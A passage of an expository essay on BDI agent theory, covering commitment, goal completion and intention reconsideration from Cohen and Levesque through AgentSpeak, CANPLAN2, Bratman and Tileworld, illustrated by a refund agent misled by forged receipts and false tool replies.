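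Cohen and Levesque's agent can stop with a true belief if the bank confirms that the refund is impossible. If the payment system never replies, the agent must still drop the goal eventually, because Cohen and Levesque assume "no infinite persistence". Before it can do so, it must believe either that the money arrived or that it never will, so it will have to adopt a belief that its evidence does not support.

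The single-minded agent can avoid this because doubt is enough to let it stop. A designer who removes that release condition to guard against forgery also removes the agent's most honest way to give up.

### Success without trying

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that Cohen and Levesque's theorem is too strong. His counterexample, which Creel quotes, concerns Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor. Suppose that Singh has a persistent goal that Kohl be on top of Mount Everest, never comes to believe that Kohl will never get there, and is always competent about whether Kohl is there. Singh could easily meet these conditions without doing anything to get Kohl there. As he says of Kohl, "He does not need to try; nor do I." Yet the theorem implies that Kohl will reach the summit.

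The problem is the assumption that Singh must eventually drop the goal. He never believes it impossible, so he can drop it only by believing that Kohl is on the summit, and competence means that this belief is true. In a later book chapter, *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh argues that this reasoning is backwards, because although agents may well drop their intentions eventually, a change inside an agent cannot force events outside it. He says of the theorem that "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", using "incompetence" in its everyday sense of not knowing how to do something.

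Singh finds Rao and Georgeff's results equally unsatisfactory. Rao and Georgeff had already partly conceded the point by remarking that Theorems 1 and 2 do not use their axiom that an agent acts on its intentions, so the conclusion is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

The Kohl example leaves the theorem valid but shows that the premises and the assumption cannot all be true of someone who sits at home wanting an event that will never happen. If Kohl stays in Germany, Singh must keep the goal forever, come to think it hopeless, or falsely believe that Kohl is on the mountain. The blind agent with an impossible refund faced nearly the same options. Cohen and Levesque's assumptions exclude the false belief by stipulating competence, so they imply that Kohl goes up Everest. In an actual agent, the false belief is a much more likely result.

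Singh instead bases success on know-how. Someone who intends to swim across a river will not succeed if they walk away from the bank, or if the only way they know of crossing is by a bridge. Singh's theorem assumes that the agent has a strategy that leads to p and knows how to carry it out. It also assumes that at each step the agent chooses an action that it knows will either complete the current part of the strategy or leave it knowing how to continue. It follows that p will happen. If agents drop an intention when they succeed, this agent will eventually drop its intention, so Singh derives what Cohen and Levesque had to assume.

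This is a better account of why agents succeed, though Singh acknowledges that it holds only under normal conditions. Singh knows how to drive to work, for instance, but will not arrive if the car breaks down or the bridge on the way collapses.

Under Singh's definition, an agent carries out a strategy knowingly only if, when the condition it is working towards first holds, it knows that the condition holds. This requires a true belief, because nobody can know something false. Another chapter, *Intentions*, lists the knowledge to identify the conditions an agent intends to achieve among the requirements for assured success. Cohen and Levesque's competence premise is similar, but requires only that the agent make no false identifications.

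According to Singh's *Know-How*, an intention leads to success when the agent has the know-how, acts on the intention and holds it long enough. A refund agent may know how to make a refund and may have begun making it, but if it accepts a forged receipt as proof that the refund is complete, it drops the intention too soon.

### Creel's repair

Creel wanted to keep Cohen and Levesque's theory but remove its implication that an agent can succeed just by being committed to a goal. Creel's 2005 thesis therefore drops the assumption that agents eventually give up every achievement goal. An agent can then forever want Kohl to be on Everest, without this implying that Kohl will ever be there.

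Creel also divides intention into a weak and a strong form. An agent weakly intends p if it has a persistent goal to bring p about by some action of its own. It strongly intends p if, in addition, it believes that it is now carrying out a particular course of action that will end with p true. A new assumption, "no infinite deferral", links commitment to action. In the version that Creel published with Christopher Menzel and Thomas Ioerger in 2007, it is equivalent to:

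```
(P-GOAL x p) ∧ ¬[BEFORE (BEL x □¬p) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
             → ◇(INTEND x p)
```

INTEND here is the strong form. The left-hand side contains the persistence and possibility premises of the original theorem. Cohen and Levesque added a competence premise and concluded that p would happen, whereas Creel and colleagues conclude only that the agent will eventually start working on the job.

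This answers Singh's complaint about idleness. To reach p, however, the agent must also be competent about its belief that it is carrying out a course of action that will bring p about. Suppose a forger has replaced the payment company's address with another. The refund agent believes it is sending a request that will pay the customer, so it strongly intends the refund and does everything Creel's assumption requires, but the customer gets nothing. The belief that has to be true is now partly about the future, and Rao and Georgeff thought real agents would find beliefs about the future hardest to get right.

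The repair also leaves the old weakness in place, because Creel keeps the definition of a persistent goal. An agent may still drop the refund when it believes that the customer has the money, so the forged receipt still works. If the receipt arrives before the agent has done anything, the agent may never form a strong intention at all. No infinite deferral rules this case out, but only by assuming that it does not happen. (It rules out too much. If a colleague makes the refund first, our agent can rightly drop the goal without ever having set about it, yet the assumption requires that at some point it does.)

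In Herzig and Longin's variant, a goal that p becomes a goal to believe p, which would make the competence premise unnecessary. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, adopt this kind of definition, partly because Cohen and Levesque's allows goals that an agent can never believe it has achieved. For example, someone might want their friends to plan a party for them without their knowledge, but believing that this had happened would spoil the surprise.

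In these logics, an agent that believes that it believes p does believe p. An agent whose goal is to believe p is therefore automatically competent about that goal, so Cohen and Levesque's proof does not need competence as a separate premise. If the remaining conditions hold, the agent is certain to succeed, but success here means only that it believes p, and a forged receipt can produce that belief.

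## Reaching the end of a plan and reaching the goal

In the theories discussed so far, an agent stops because of something it believes. Many agent programs instead stop when their plan has no steps left, without checking any belief about the goal. Programmers call the goal of such a program a procedural goal, or an event-goal, because acquiring it is an event that triggers a plan. A declarative goal is a condition, and the agent is finished when it believes the condition holds.

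### Stopping when the plan runs out

AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents that Rao introduced in 1996, uses event-goals. Its programs consist of some initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a context that the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and a body of steps. A refund plan might be:

```
+!refund(O) : returned(O) <- pay(O); notify(O).
```

The trigger, +!refund(O), is the event of acquiring the goal of refunding order O. When it occurs, the agent looks for a plan with that trigger whose context it believes to be true (here, that the customer has returned the goods) and adds the plan's body to its intentions. The agent then asks the payment tool to pay and writes to the customer. The intention disappears after these steps because none are left.

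Suppose the tool replies "ok" but issues nothing, perhaps because someone left it in test mode. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge explain that Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, assumes that whatever carries out an action will report whether the action was executed. The agent treats the "ok" as such a report, so it moves on, tells the customer that the money is coming, and stops.

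The agent doesn't need to believe at any point in this run that the customer has the money. The word "refund" only links the goal to the plan, and a programmer could change it to "job7" throughout without affecting what the agent does. Cohen and Levesque's theorem doesn't cover this agent because the agent had no persistent goal. Its progress through the plan was enough to make it drop the refund, without believing that the refund was either complete or impossible.

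*Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) says that BDI systems typically treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, and usually count it as complete when a plan for it has succeeded. The paper proposes estimating partial completion from the resources a goal uses and the effects it brings about. For the refund, the effects would be the better guide, because an estimate based on resources alone could rise with every request the agent sent to the broken tool.

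An AgentSpeak agent can also give up too early. If the payment system is down for five minutes, the agent cannot take its next step. Sardina and Padgham point out in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* that the language then allows the agent to drop the whole intention. A single-minded agent would keep the refund as its goal, because it would still believe the refund was attainable. The AgentSpeak agent has no record of what its plan is for, so it can't tell whether the goal is unattainable or the plan is just stuck.

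### Giving the goal its own conditions

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, designed a language called CAN to separate the fate of the goal from the fate of the plan. A goal in CAN has the form:

```
Goal(s, P, f)
```

This means that the agent tries to achieve s using the plans P, and fails if f becomes true. For the refund, s would be that the shop has refunded the order, and f that the shop has no way to pay. If the agent already believes s or f, it does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from P, and abandons the rest of that plan if it comes to believe s or f partway through. If the plan runs to its end and the agent believes neither, it starts on P again.

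Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair, so the cat sets off by way of a shelf, happens to find food on the shelf, and eats it without going on to the table. In another version, someone moves the food. The cat completes its plan by reaching the table but has to keep looking, because its goal was to reach food.

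Success by luck is a standard test for these systems. *GROVE*, Leask's thesis on how agents revise their intentions, describes a Mars rover whose wheels slip as it backs up to a collection bin, so that a rock falls in by accident. The rover should drop its intention to deposit that rock, even though it didn't succeed in the way it intended. Similarly, if a colleague refunds the coat first, an agent with a declarative goal can stop as soon as it learns of the refund. The AgentSpeak agent above might know that the customer already had the money and still pay again, because no step of its plan checks that belief.

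However, the cat has to notice that the table is empty, and the sample plans from Winikoff and colleagues do not make it look when it arrives. The cat surveys the room before planning its route, and after each jump the plan itself updates the cat's belief about its location. If the food vanished while the cat was in the air, the cat would land believing that both it and the food were on the table, which satisfies its success condition. It would then carry out its plan to eat and delete the belief that it is hungry.

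Winikoff and colleagues define success by the state of the world, but the rules that run a CAN program test the agent's beliefs. To prove that the two agree, they assume that a condition holds in the world exactly when it follows from what the agent believes. This assumption is stronger than Cohen and Levesque's competence premise because it rules out unnoticed success as well as false beliefs that a goal has been achieved.

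Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, builds on CAN and a successor, CANPLAN. CANPLAN could make an agent too persistent. In their example, an agent wants to quench its thirst, sets out to buy a can of soda, and finds that the shop has only bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent might drop the whole goal, and a CANPLAN agent might wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. A CANPLAN2 agent gives up on the soda and buys the water. It restarts the plans for a goal only if one of them currently applies. If none does, it can try another way of achieving the higher goal, or wait if there isn't one.

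Sardina and Padgham also prove that if a CANPLAN2 agent starts without any goal it believes achieved or impossible, it will never have such a goal at the end of a program cycle. They say this guarantees that the agent will never want what is "currently true", but the theorem concerns only beliefs, so it also guarantees that an agent deceived into believing it has achieved its goal will promptly stop pursuing it. CANPLAN2 thus removes the freedom that Rao and Georgeff's axioms gave an agent to keep its goal while it double-checked.

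### Commitment strategies as lines of code

AgentSpeak programmers can have declarative goals without changing language. The simplest method that Hübner and colleagues describe is to end the plan with a test of whether the agent believes the goal achieved. Around this test they build templates for the different commitment strategies. Their open-minded template, applied to the refund, gives roughly this program:

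```
+!refunded(O) : refunded(O) <- true.
+!refunded(O) : returned(O) <- pay(O); ?refunded(O).
+!refunded(O) : true        <- !refunded(O).
-!refunded(O) : true        <- !refunded(O).
+refunded(O)  : true        <- .dropGoal(refunded(O), true).
```

+no_route(O)    : true      <- .dropGoal(refunded(O), false).
-wants_money(O) : true      <- .dropGoal(refunded(O), true).
```

The top five lines on their own make a blindly committed agent. If it already believes that it has refunded the order, it does nothing. Otherwise it pays and then uses the question mark to test its belief. If no plan applies or a plan fails, it tries again. It stops when it gains the belief refunded(O). Adding the line about no_route(O) makes the agent single-minded, and adding the line about wants_money(O) as well makes it open-minded. All three programs contain a line for the completion belief, which also appears in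 all three of Rao and Georgeff's axioms.

Some differences between the code and the logic would matter to a deceiver. This single-minded agent stops only if it believes that there is no way to pay, whereas Rao and Georgeff's stopped if it doubted that there was one. The open-minded agent is easier to mislead about the reason for its goal than the agent of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, which had to believe that the reason no longer held. This program drops the goal as soon as the belief wants_money(O) disappears, even if no contrary belief replaces it.

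When the reason for the goal goes away, the program also drops the goal as a success, because of the word "true" in its last line. If the refund was one step in a larger plan to settle a complaint, the agent moves on to the next step as though it had made the refund. A forged letter asking for the coat back could therefore lead the agent to mark the complaint as settled.

### What the agent writes down when the tool replies "ok"

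A declarative refund agent that receives the misleading "ok" may or may not be fooled, depending on what its programmer has it record.

Suppose the agent records only that the tool accepted the request. It then does not believe that it has refunded the order, so the test at the end of the plan fails. The "ok" has not deceived the agent, but the program above makes it resend the request for as long as the tool keeps replying "ok". If the tool is slow rather than broken, each request might send the customer another $60.

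Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that CANPLAN2 has a similar weakness when a plan can always run but never brings about the goal. Hübner and colleagues offer a template in which the agent marks each plan as tried and doesn't use it again. If the refund agent used that template and had a second plan that looks up the payment in the bank's records, it would check an unconfirmed "ok" against those records.

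If the agent instead records the "ok" as refunded(O), it has a false completion belief and drops the goal. The tool's reply was true if "ok" meant only that the tool had received the request. The error came from the line of code that turned the reply into a belief about the refund.

The agent may believe the refund has been made without receiving a reply. In CANPLAN2, a programmer describes each action by its preconditions and effects, and when the agent performs an action, the language adds the expected effects to the agent's beliefs. If the description of the payment action lists the refund as an effect, the agent believes the refund has been made as soon as it acts. Sensors can correct this belief, because in each cycle the agent takes a step, reads its sensors, and only then drops the goals it believes achieved. A bank feed that immediately reported no payment would delete the false belief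 before the agent dropped the goal, but a report the next morning would come too late.

A declarative goal protects an agent against mistaking the end of a plan for success, but it also means that any source able to add the success condition to the agent's beliefs can end the goal. If someone forges a note from a colleague saying that the order has already been refunded, the AgentSpeak agent with the event-goal ignores it and pays the customer, provided its payment tool works. The declarative agent stops if it believes the note, perhaps before it has sent any requests.

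### Restating the refund as a maintenance goal

An agent keeps a maintenance goal even after it believes the condition is true, so the shop might try restating the refund as a maintenance goal. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, describes the states such a goal would go through. Every goal starts as pending until the agent decides to pursue it, and the agent can suspend a goal and resume it later. A goal to perform a task or achieve a condition goes from pending to active, and the agent looks for a plan.

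Perform goals are procedural and end when the plan does. After completing a plan for an achieve goal, the agent checks the success condition and looks for another plan if it is not met. If it finds none, it drops the goal as a failure, so it has no reason to tell the customer that the money is on its way. An agent that receives the same perform goal three times carries it out three times, so if three members of staff each asked for the coat refund, the shop could pay $180. If the refund were an achieve goal, the shop might pay only once.

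A maintenance goal goes from pending to a waiting state, where the agent runs no plans for it. When the agent believes the condition to be maintained has become false, or predicts that it will, the goal becomes active and the agent adopts an achieve goal to restore or protect the condition. Once the agent believes this has worked, the maintenance goal goes back to waiting.

If the refund agent records the "ok" as a refund, its maintenance goal therefore returns to waiting with the customer unpaid, and the agent is as idle as if it had dropped the goal. Unlike an agent that dropped the goal, though, it resumes work if a bank statement or a complaint later corrects its belief, without anyone having to give it the task again. But nothing in the life cycle makes the agent look for such a correction. Hübner and colleagues use a maintenance goal for a robot's battery, where it works well because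 the robot keeps receiving readings of its charge. A refund agent gets no similar updates on whether the customer has been paid unless someone arranges them.

Their template for maintenance goals would be harmful here without such an arrangement. It first gives the agent the belief that the condition is true, and relies on perception to correct that belief soon if it is false. A refund agent with no feed of payment data would start out believing that the customer had the money, and would never send a request.

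The shop would also have to choose the condition carefully. If the condition were "the customer has the $60", a customer who spent the money would be due another refund. A better condition is "the shop has paid the customer $60 for the coat", which stays true once the payment is made. After a real payment, the shop would then act on the maintenance goal only to correct mistakes.

That may be worth having, but the agent then has to keep a goal for every refund it has ever made, or 73,000 goals after a year at 200 refunds a day. Thangarajah and colleagues allow a maintenance goal to end when a success condition is met, such as the customer's confirmation, but the agent would again be relying on a belief that could be false. The goal can also end if the agent tries to restore the maintained condition and fails. While the goal lasts, it exposes the shop to the opposite deception, in which a customer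 who has the money claims that it never arrived and perhaps collects a second $60.

CANPLAN2 offers a less demanding alternative, standing rules that make an agent consider adopting a goal whenever it believes that some condition holds. In Sardina and Padgham's example, an idle robot adopts the goal of cleaning when it believes the room is dirty. The shop could write a single rule for all its orders that makes the agent adopt a refund as a goal if a customer has returned the goods and the agent does not believe that it has refunded the customer. The rule would reopen a case closed on a false "ok" as soon as the agent stopped believing that it had paid. A nightly comparison with the bank's ledger could remove that belief, but the shop would have to program the comparison separately.

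## When an agent should reopen a settled intention

The shop could compare its refunds with the bank's ledger every night, every hour or after every payment. Checking more often would catch mistakes sooner but leave the agent less time to make refunds. An agent faces the same trade-off with any settled intention, and the commitment axioms don't specify how readily it should reopen one. If it does so too readily, it loses the benefit of having settled its intentions, but if it hardly ever does so, it carries on with plans that no longer make sense.

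### Judging the habit rather than the case

Bratman notes that reconsidering an intention takes time and tends to unsettle other plans, because people arrange those plans around what they have already decided. If the traveller reconsidered the Sunday flight, this might disrupt the spouse's evening too. It can therefore be reasonable to act on an intention that one would have dropped on reflection.

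In Bratman's example, someone decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might not change their mind, in which case the effort would be wasted. Or it might lead them to prefer the concert, but by too little to justify the time and trouble of changing plans. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change the decision and the change would be worth more than the effort of reconsidering.

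Ideally people would reconsider in exactly those cases, but they can't identify them without much of the thinking they are trying to avoid. Bratman observes that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They mostly act from habit, which includes what they tend to notice and what strikes them as a problem. So Bratman assesses the habit first. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires is good enough, and a particular failure to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. The theatregoer who pays the higher price without a second thought may be acting reasonably even if the concert would have been better that night.

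Good habits about when to reconsider also help people coordinate. If you know a friend rarely reopens lunch plans, you will go to more trouble to keep the appointment. Someone starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if they trust themselves not to treat every setback as an excuse to reconsider.

These habits matter only when news counts against the plan without ruling it out, as the higher price does. Bratman calls such news a *prima facie* trigger. If the theatregoer instead hears that the concert is worse than they thought, they have one more reason to do what they already intend, and normally no reason to reconsider. If they learn that the theatre has burned down, they have to reconsider whatever their habits are, because, according to Bratman, nobody can rationally intend what they believe they cannot do.

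Bratman doesn't discuss completion at this point, but believing that one has already done what one intended seems, like the fire, to be a reason to reconsider. Stable habits would therefore keep an agent from reconsidering a refund over news that only made it less attractive, such as a rise in the payment company's fees, but not if the agent believed a forged receipt showing that the refund had already been made.

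Bratman also has to answer an objection that J. J. C. Smart first raised against rule utilitarianism. Suppose a generally good habit would keep an agent to its plan, but it is obvious to the agent that it would do better to abandon the plan, even allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering. Sticking to the plan would then look like superstition. Bratman responds by limiting his theory so that an agent must reconsider when it is obvious to the agent that doing so would be worth it, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgment.

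The exception for distrust matters when other people may be trying to deceive the agent. A good forgery makes it seem obvious that the agent should abandon its plan. An agent that always acted on what seemed obvious would do so, and a designer would therefore want it to treat an unverified source as a reason for distrust.

Designers may be able to go further. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes people sick but doesn't kill them. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon nobody has a reason to drink, and someone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. The philosopher Edward McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention and then drinks, because people with that policy get the money.

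Bratman rejects this advice for people, who have to justify both the policy and the drinking to themselves, but he conjectures that it may be right for someone designing a machine. The designer can work out which policy does best in the long run and build it in, without ever having to decide whether to drink the toxin. On this view, a designer could reasonably build an agent that refuses to reopen certain intentions even when the case for reopening them looks overwhelming.

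### Resolutions

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) describes a resolution as an intention partly meant to defeat contrary desires that the agent fears it will have later. For example, someone might resolve in the morning to work that evening, knowing that by then they will want to do something more enjoyable.

A young smoker has good reason to give up soon, but one more cigarette will do her little harm. It is reasonable for her to smoke this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but not if she has resolved to stop today. Her resolution alone appears to determine whether smoking it is reasonable, yet it would be odd if people could create a reason to do something simply by deciding to do it.

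Holton's solution relies on the difference between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. The smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider when a desire for a cigarette prompts her to. If she reconsiders anyway, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably revise it. A handout on MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same distinction. It is irrational to reconsider, decide one ought to revise, and then not do so, but it isn't irrational to leave the question closed, even if opening it would have led to a revision.

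Like Bratman, Holton thinks that nonreconsideration has to come from ingrained habit, because anyone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already started reconsidering. This makes Holton's verdict on the toxin puzzle less firm than McClennen's or Bratman's. Holton thinks that someone who reconsiders in the afternoon, when they are due to drink the toxin, should revise their intention to drink it, but he finds it harder to say whether they should reconsider at all.

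Temptation can change beliefs as well as desires. The summary of the 2004 paper *Rational Resolve* in Holton's online *Bibliography* reports evidence that tempted people revise their beliefs, and not necessarily irrationally. Holton answers that a resolute person can prevent this revision by not reopening the questions of what to do and what it would be best to do.

A refund agent might have a similar policy. If the shop knew that forged receipts were circulating by email, it could build the agent so that an email alone would not make it reconsider whether a customer has the money. This would work against the forgeries, but the agent would also ignore genuine emailed receipts, and the shop would have to know beforehand which channel the forger would use.

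Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, treats a resolution as two intentions, one to act and a higher-level one about the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the higher-level intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that replace the higher-level intention with a desire. The objection also applies to programs. If the shop stores its rule about emails where incoming emails can alter it, a forger can change the rule and then send the receipt.

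### The filter override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for an agent with habits similar to those Bratman describes. One component suggests ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another suggests new options when its surroundings change. A compatibility filter then blocks any option that conflicts with those plans. The agent deliberates only about the remaining options, much as the traveller compared the cab and the bus and ignored the afternoon limousine.

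If the filter blocked every conflicting option, the agent could never change its plans. A filter override therefore runs alongside the filter and lets through a conflicting option that meets any of certain conditions. The agent then weighs that option against its existing plan. It may still keep the plan, so the override causes reconsideration but not necessarily revision.

The override has to be quicker than deliberation, because filtering is meant to save the agent from deliberating. An agent that took as long to decide whether to reconsider as to decide what to do might as well deliberate about everything. A quick test will make mistakes, and Bratman and colleagues accept this. They also point out in a footnote that if the override let through only the options the agent should choose, the agent could adopt each one without deliberating.

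"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. Its example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and takes a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds on arrival | What Rosie does | Did it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns up the contrast | Yes: this is far cheaper than a new tube |
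| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No: the deliberation cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable, but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No: the deliberation changed nothing |
| A spare tube that is worse than the one Rosie brought | Goes ahead without reconsidering | Yes: Rosie would have kept to the plan anyway |
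| A spare tube that is slightly better, when Rosie has time to compare them | Goes ahead without reconsidering | No: an easy comparison would have improved the repair |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, when Rosie has other important work | Goes ahead without reconsidering | Yes: comparing them would have held up the other work |

No setting of the override gets all six cases right. If new tubes are expensive, Rosie may do well to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste time on a tube too old to save. If the new tubes are all much alike, Rosie may do best never to compare them. A setting that prevents more wasted deliberation will usually also cause the agent to miss more good opportunities.

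Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities. This would be sensible in an office full of faulty displays, but people who wanted the agent to fail could exploit it by sending pointless alarms until the agent learned to ignore a real one.

False completion beliefs can bypass the override because it deals with options, and "the display already works" is a reason to have no plan rather than an option. Bratman and colleagues treat the monitoring of existing plans against new beliefs as a separate design problem, and leave it open. Making the override less sensitive would therefore not stop Rosie from going home after a false report that the display was working again.

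### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In 1990 Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld, a simulated world for testing such policies. As Cariani describes it, an agent moves around a square grid and earns points by filling holes. A hole is a group of neighbouring cells with a point value, and the agent fills it by pushing a tile onto each cell. Obstacles stand in the way, and new holes appear as the agent works. Pollack and Ringuette intended this as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

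Their agent could choose the hole with the most points, or it could use a formula they called likely value:

```
likely value =                    score of the hole
               ------------------------------------------------------
               distance to the hole + 2 × (distances from hole to tiles)
```

Suppose a 5-point hole is six steps away and needs three tiles, which are two, two and three steps from it. Its likely value is 5 ÷ (6 + 14), or 0.25. A 2-point hole is four steps away and needs one tile, which is one step from it, so its likely value is 2 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 0.33. An agent that considers only points chooses the 5-point hole, while an agent that uses likely value chooses the 2-point hole.

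The override in this program makes the agent reconsider when the value of a new hole minus the value of its current target is greater than v. If v is 1, an agent heading for a 7-point hole ignores a new 2-point hole but deliberates about a 9-point one. If v is minus infinity, the agent deliberates about every new hole.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. Holes appear at random and vanish after a time if the agent has not reached them. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness by dividing its score by the maximum it could in principle have scored. An agent that filled holes worth 60 points when 100 were available would have an effectiveness of 0.6.

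They varied the rate of world change, which is how fast the world's clock runs compared with the agent's. In a faster world, the agent can take fewer steps before a given hole vanishes. They also varied how long the agent spent making a plan while the world went on changing. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, an agent that replanned after every four steps, and a bold agent that always carried out its whole plan before making another.

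To see why planning time matters, suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and nothing changes on the way.

| Agent | Plans made | Total time if a plan takes 4 units | Total time if a plan takes half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 1 | 12 | 8.5 |
| **Replans every 4 steps** | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| **Replans every step** | 8 | 40 | 12 |

When planning is slow, the most cautious agent takes more than three times as long as the bold one, and many holes will vanish before it reaches them. When planning is quick, caution slows the agent much less. But when the world changes, the bold agent may keep walking towards a hole that has gone or pass by a better one that has just appeared.

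The experiments supported this. Bold agents did best when planning took a long time, and cautious agents improved relative to bold ones as planning became faster and the world changed more quickly. Cariani's summary, that cautious agents do best when the environment changes very fast, is a little too simple because it leaves out planning time.

Kinny and Georgeff then let the bold agent replan early, but only if its target vanished. This agent was more effective than the more cautious ones at every rate of change they tested. It saved nearly as much planning time as an ordinary bold agent and no longer walked to holes that had disappeared. The result fits the view of Bratman and colleagues, because the agent reconsiders in response to a relevant event and not just because time has passed.

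### A false report that the target has gone

These results all assume that the agent's information is accurate. Kinny and Georgeff's agents could not foresee changes, but they had perfect knowledge of the grid's current state and used no resources to obtain it. A target that seemed to have vanished had therefore always vanished. The experiments measured how much an agent gains by responding to true reports, but they included no false reports and so could not weigh that gain against the harm of being misled.

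The agent that did best in the experiments outperformed the ordinary bold agent because it reconsiders when its target disappears. Someone who can send it a false signal that the target has gone can therefore make it abandon a hole it could have filled and plan a route to another. If they repeat the signal whenever the agent is one step from its target, it never fills a hole and its effectiveness is zero. The ordinary bold agent doesn't look for the signal, so it walks to the hole and scores.

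The more cautious agents are vulnerable too, because they read the state of the grid each time they replan. An agent that replans after every step will be fooled at its next step, while one that replans every four steps might miss a short signal, but only if the signal happens to fall between replans.

The bold agent should still watch its surroundings, because holes do vanish, often in a fast world. But the value of the signal depends on when it arrives. If an agent on a ten-step journey turns back after the first step, it saves nine steps if the signal is true and wastes one if it is false. After the ninth step, it saves one or wastes nine. An agent that is nearly there has little to gain by believing the signal, and it can usually find out more by taking the last step and looking.

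For the refund agent, a case file that a colleague has marked "closed" is the equivalent of a vanished target. Stopping whenever it sees that mark takes the agent almost no time and works well if its colleagues are honest, but a forger can exploit this rule, most effectively by adding the mark just before the agent sends the payment.

### Deciding at run time whether to deliberate

In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the designer chose the agent's policy before the agent started work, which is awkward if nobody knows how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), wanted the agent to choose its policy as it worked.

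Their agent runs in a loop. It observes its surroundings, updates its beliefs, and calls a function that determines whether to reconsider its intentions. If the function returns "yes", the agent generates options, chooses its intentions again, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer suits them. It then takes the next step of its plan. The function should return "yes" only when deliberating would change the agent's intentions.

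To approximate this, Schut and Wooldridge adapt a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take. Reasoning about whether to reason in this way is known as metareasoning. The agent's default is to take the next step of its current plan, and it compares this with stopping to think:

```
value of deliberating = expected benefit of the action it would lead to,
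                        compared with the next planned step
                      − cost of the time it would take
```

The agent deliberates if this value is positive. It can't know what deliberation would lead to without deliberating, so it estimates the benefit from what it knows about how its surroundings tend to change. Schut and Wooldridge assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and that these stay fixed, which they admit is demanding. To keep the calculation short, the agent looks only one step ahead and treats a single round of deliberation as final. In their Tileworld experiments, an agent using this method outperformed agents with fixed policies.

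Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons gave a simpler rule in 2004, which Cariani reports. The agent compares two numbers:

```
q1 = distance from the agent to its target

q2 = average distance from the agent to a location on the grid
     ---------------------------------------------------------
     estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

If q2 > q1, keep the intention. Otherwise, deliberate.
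```

Cariani describes q1 as an estimate of how desirable the current intention is, and q2 as an estimate of how desirable it would be to deliberate. Both are more like distances, so a lower number is better. If many new holes have appeared, one is probably close by, so q2 is low.

Suppose the agent is four steps from its target and the average distance is six. After one new hole, q2 is 6, which is more than 4, so the agent carries on. After two new holes, q2 is 3, so it deliberates. When it is one step from its target, it deliberates only after six new holes. The rule therefore makes the agent more committed as it gets closer to finishing, without a separate instruction.

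A deceiver can also exploit this by falsely reporting new holes, which lowers q2. Enough false reports will keep the agent deliberating when it should be walking. In the 2001 version, the agent works out the value of deliberating from its beliefs, including its beliefs about how fast its environment changes. If someone convinces it that its environment rarely changes, it will place little value on deliberating again. An agent that decides for itself when to reconsider can adapt to conditions its designer did not foresee, but it relies on its own beliefs to judge when its plans might be wrong.

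The 2004 paper's second design uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice for agents that cannot see the whole state of their surroundings. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them with each observation, so it doesn't need the perfect knowledge that Kinny and Georgeff assumed. If its model allows for a sensor that sometimes loses sight of a hole, the agent can give less weight to a report that the hole has gone. This helps agents with faulty sensors, but it helps less against a forger. The agent discounts the report by the error rate in its model, and the forger may send false reports far more often than the sensor fails, or save them for when they do the most damage.

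### Cariani's alternative

Cariani doubts that q1 and q2 are good estimates of what they are meant to measure. The rule uses the agent's position and the number of new holes, but ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. Which facts matter can also change during a game. Suppose an agent is trying to reach 100 points as quickly as possible and has 99. A nearby 1-point hole is now as good as a nearby 5-point hole and better than a distant one, but the rule doesn't account for this.

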